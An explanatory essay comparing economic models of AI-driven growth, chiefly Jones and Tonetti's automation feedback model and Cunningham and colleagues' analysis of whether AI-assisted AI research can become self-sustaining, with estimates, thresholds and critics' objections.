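Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth includes a feedback loop. More automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and the resulting ideas improve the machines, which can then take over more tasks. But ideas also get harder to find. With the values they take from Bloom and colleagues, research effort must grow eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep the growth of ideas from slowing.

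One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950. The other gives machines throughout the economy the lead they have had in the computer industry. The draft of March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary, has these results:

| | Past pattern continues | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
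| Economic growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| End of the path | Still speeding up slowly in 2075 | Infinite income shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

If the past pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. In the model, income becomes infinite when machines do every task and nothing is left to limit growth, but this is not a forecast.

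The dates in the computer simulation shouldn't be taken literally either, because the American economy did not start growing at 4.2% a year in 2020. They make more sense as years counted from whenever such a change begins, so that growth takes about 20 years to approach 10%. The numbers also vary between drafts. In Jones's slides from May 2026, this simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", starts at 4.7% and climbs to 13.0%, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

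The simulation that makes the whole economy "like the computer industry" is not an upper limit, because it copies only part of that industry's success. It includes the machines' lead of 9.5% but leaves out the baseline of up to 9.0%, which was the larger part of computer makers' growth. In both simulations, people improve at their tasks by just 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

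Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the total strength of the feedback, with 1 as the threshold. They show that it is roughly:

(people's improvement + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ growth of total output

The factor 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3.

Past pattern: (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3% ≈ 1.0

Computer industry: (0.5% + 1.43 × 4%) ÷ 3% ≈ 2.1

Feedback under the past pattern is 0.95, just below the threshold, so growth settles at 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. If the automation rates were half as high, the same formula would give about 0.6 for the past pattern and 1.1 for an economy that automated like the computer industry, so even the latter would barely pass the threshold.

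Jones and Tonetti don't know whether machines will ever be able to do every task, so they try three possibilities. If the past pattern continues, which one is right makes no visible difference for 75 years, but it matters a great deal in the end. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the remaining 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would then fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

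### The feedback loop in AI research

In Jones and Tonetti's model, all ideas belong to a single stock that improves every kind of machine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that such a model can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. Cunningham and colleagues model this case.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI models more capable, so that the models give researchers more help. The feedback elasticity adds the two effects, and progress speeds up by itself if:

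direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

Take invented values. The direct effect is 0.6. Algorithms that are 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable raise the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.6%:

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

When algorithms become twice as good, the yearly improvement grows by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87. It would have to double to keep the percentage rate constant, so progress slows by about 7%. If more capable models helped research twice as much, the exponent would rise from 0.9 to 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. The yearly improvement would then grow by a factor of about 2.3, and progress would speed up by about 15% with the same researchers and chips.

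Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity for chip making well below 1. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate implies about 0.8 if doubling the effort doubles the progress.

### The estimate of 9% against 15%

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms have to become about 15% better to raise a model's score by one point. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies that 15% better algorithms make further progress about 15% harder. A one-point gain therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself.

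Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if its research became 15% more productive when staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using AI:

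4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, below the threshold. To reach it, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

Staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only about 2% to 4% per point.

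The average could also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The gain would have risen from 6% per point to 19%, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite estimates of progress in algorithms that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, their formula gives these thresholds:

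| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, a return of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the rate used in the calculation, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what AI companies would have to measure, since it is far too rough to show which side of the threshold they are on.

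### Weak links inside AI research

AI research consists of tasks that depend on one another, so weak links could limit it as they limit the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Cognitive work makes up the same share of GDP in Jones and Tonetti's example, so their formula gives the same gains here. With unlimited automated researchers but no more chips, research would go only 19% faster at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% faster at 0.5, but more than three times as fast at 0.75. These figures leave out any savings from automated researchers running experiments more efficiently.

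Nobody knows which elasticity applies. A study by two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, but the results were inconclusive. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

Some improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model's capabilities equal its training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and that compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more chips. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that need large scale because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply,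 researchers might look for methods that work well in small training runs.

Automated researchers can also run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% gain in speed by human contributors had cost about $2,500. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence of what happens in a large laboratory.

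AI can also help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only the second. Making the second ten times as fast cuts the run from 100 hours to 55, but no speedup can cut it below 50. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Judgement could be a weak link of this kind, since Claude rarely improved on researchers' good decisions in Anthropic's tests. Cunningham and colleagues also report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems.

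Weak links also limit progress within AI research, so having AI do most of the work doesn't guarantee that the research will speed up. But AI research has fewer physical tasks than the economy as a whole, and its weak links may be easier to remove.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones. In their account, only the narrow ones feed back into research, so AI research can accelerate without much effect on the economy.

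If the feedback elasticity is 1.1, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Broad capabilities accelerate too only if their response to better algorithms shrinks by less than 0.1% each time algorithms improve by 1%. Otherwise, AI research can speed up while AI's usefulness in most jobs grows at a steady or slowing pace.

This could happen because computers can check some kinds of work automatically. An AI system can test thousands of changes to a program and keep the fastest, but it can't test thousands of ways to run a school. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to be narrow before it is broad, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and games and slower ones in messier fields. The gains could still spread later, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn new jobs from very little experience.

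A narrow boom is hard to fund, however. Developers need more chips, and the revenue that pays for chips comes mostly from work that customers value. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a larger version of their model, in which better AI raises revenue, which pays for computing power and data, which make AI better still. This loop adds to the feedback from research, so AI progress can become self-sustaining even if research feedback alone is too weak. But a boom that depends on revenue can't stay confined to AI research for long unless investors keep funding it.

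### Critics who expect faster automation

Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is almost entirely about the automation rate. Bayesian Investor thinks robots that can do general labour about as well as people will arrive around 2030, and the elasticity of substitution will stop mattering once no weak link depends on human labour. Other limits, such as energy, would remain.

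This fits the model, in which growth explodes once machines can do every task. Bayesian Investor also fairly objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI systems could have had much effect. But the forecast assumes that the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR has measured mostly in software, will carry over to physical work such as rewiring a building. The post offers little evidence for that.

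Coey was responding to an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. He expects companies to direct research at whichever tasks hold them back, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow with investment instead of with the population. Finally, AI may change research itself by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier discoveries. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

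Digital workers are the strongest of these suggestions, because they would relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. But they would relieve it only for tasks that AI can perform, so the automation rate is again decisive. Directed research is less of a departure from the past, because companies have always had good reason to work on their bottlenecks. Historical automation rates already include the effects of that work.

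Jones accepts that growth could explode, but he expects it to take decades even after a break with the past. His examples are jobs in which machines took over the obvious task sooner than the whole job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. The development of self-driving cars has also taken more than 20 years since a desert race in 2005. These cases show that the last tasks in a job can take a long time to automate, but they involved specialised systems, and the critics argue that general-purpose AI will be different.

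### What decides whether a boom spreads

If the feedback elasticity is below 1, AI progress depends on growing inputs, as progress in chips did. The boom can still last for decades if customers or investors pay for those inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can accelerate without growing inputs, but we can't tell from the elasticity whether other industries benefit.

Whether a boom in AI research spreads to the wider economy depends first on whether better algorithms keep improving broad capabilities. If they don't, the boom stays within AI research and similar fields, such as mathematics and software. If they do, the size of the wider gain depends on the elasticity of substitution and on how much of the economy's work AI can do. Even unlimited cognitive work might raise output by only about a fifth. Growth keeps accelerating only if machines also take over most of the remaining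 tasks, including physical ones, and Jones and his critics disagree mainly about how fast that would happen.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers. In an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones explains that production requires every link in a chain to work, but damaging one link can be enough to cause great harm. His example is an AI system with superhuman programming skills, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a system could have drastic effects while the economy was still growing at 2% a year.
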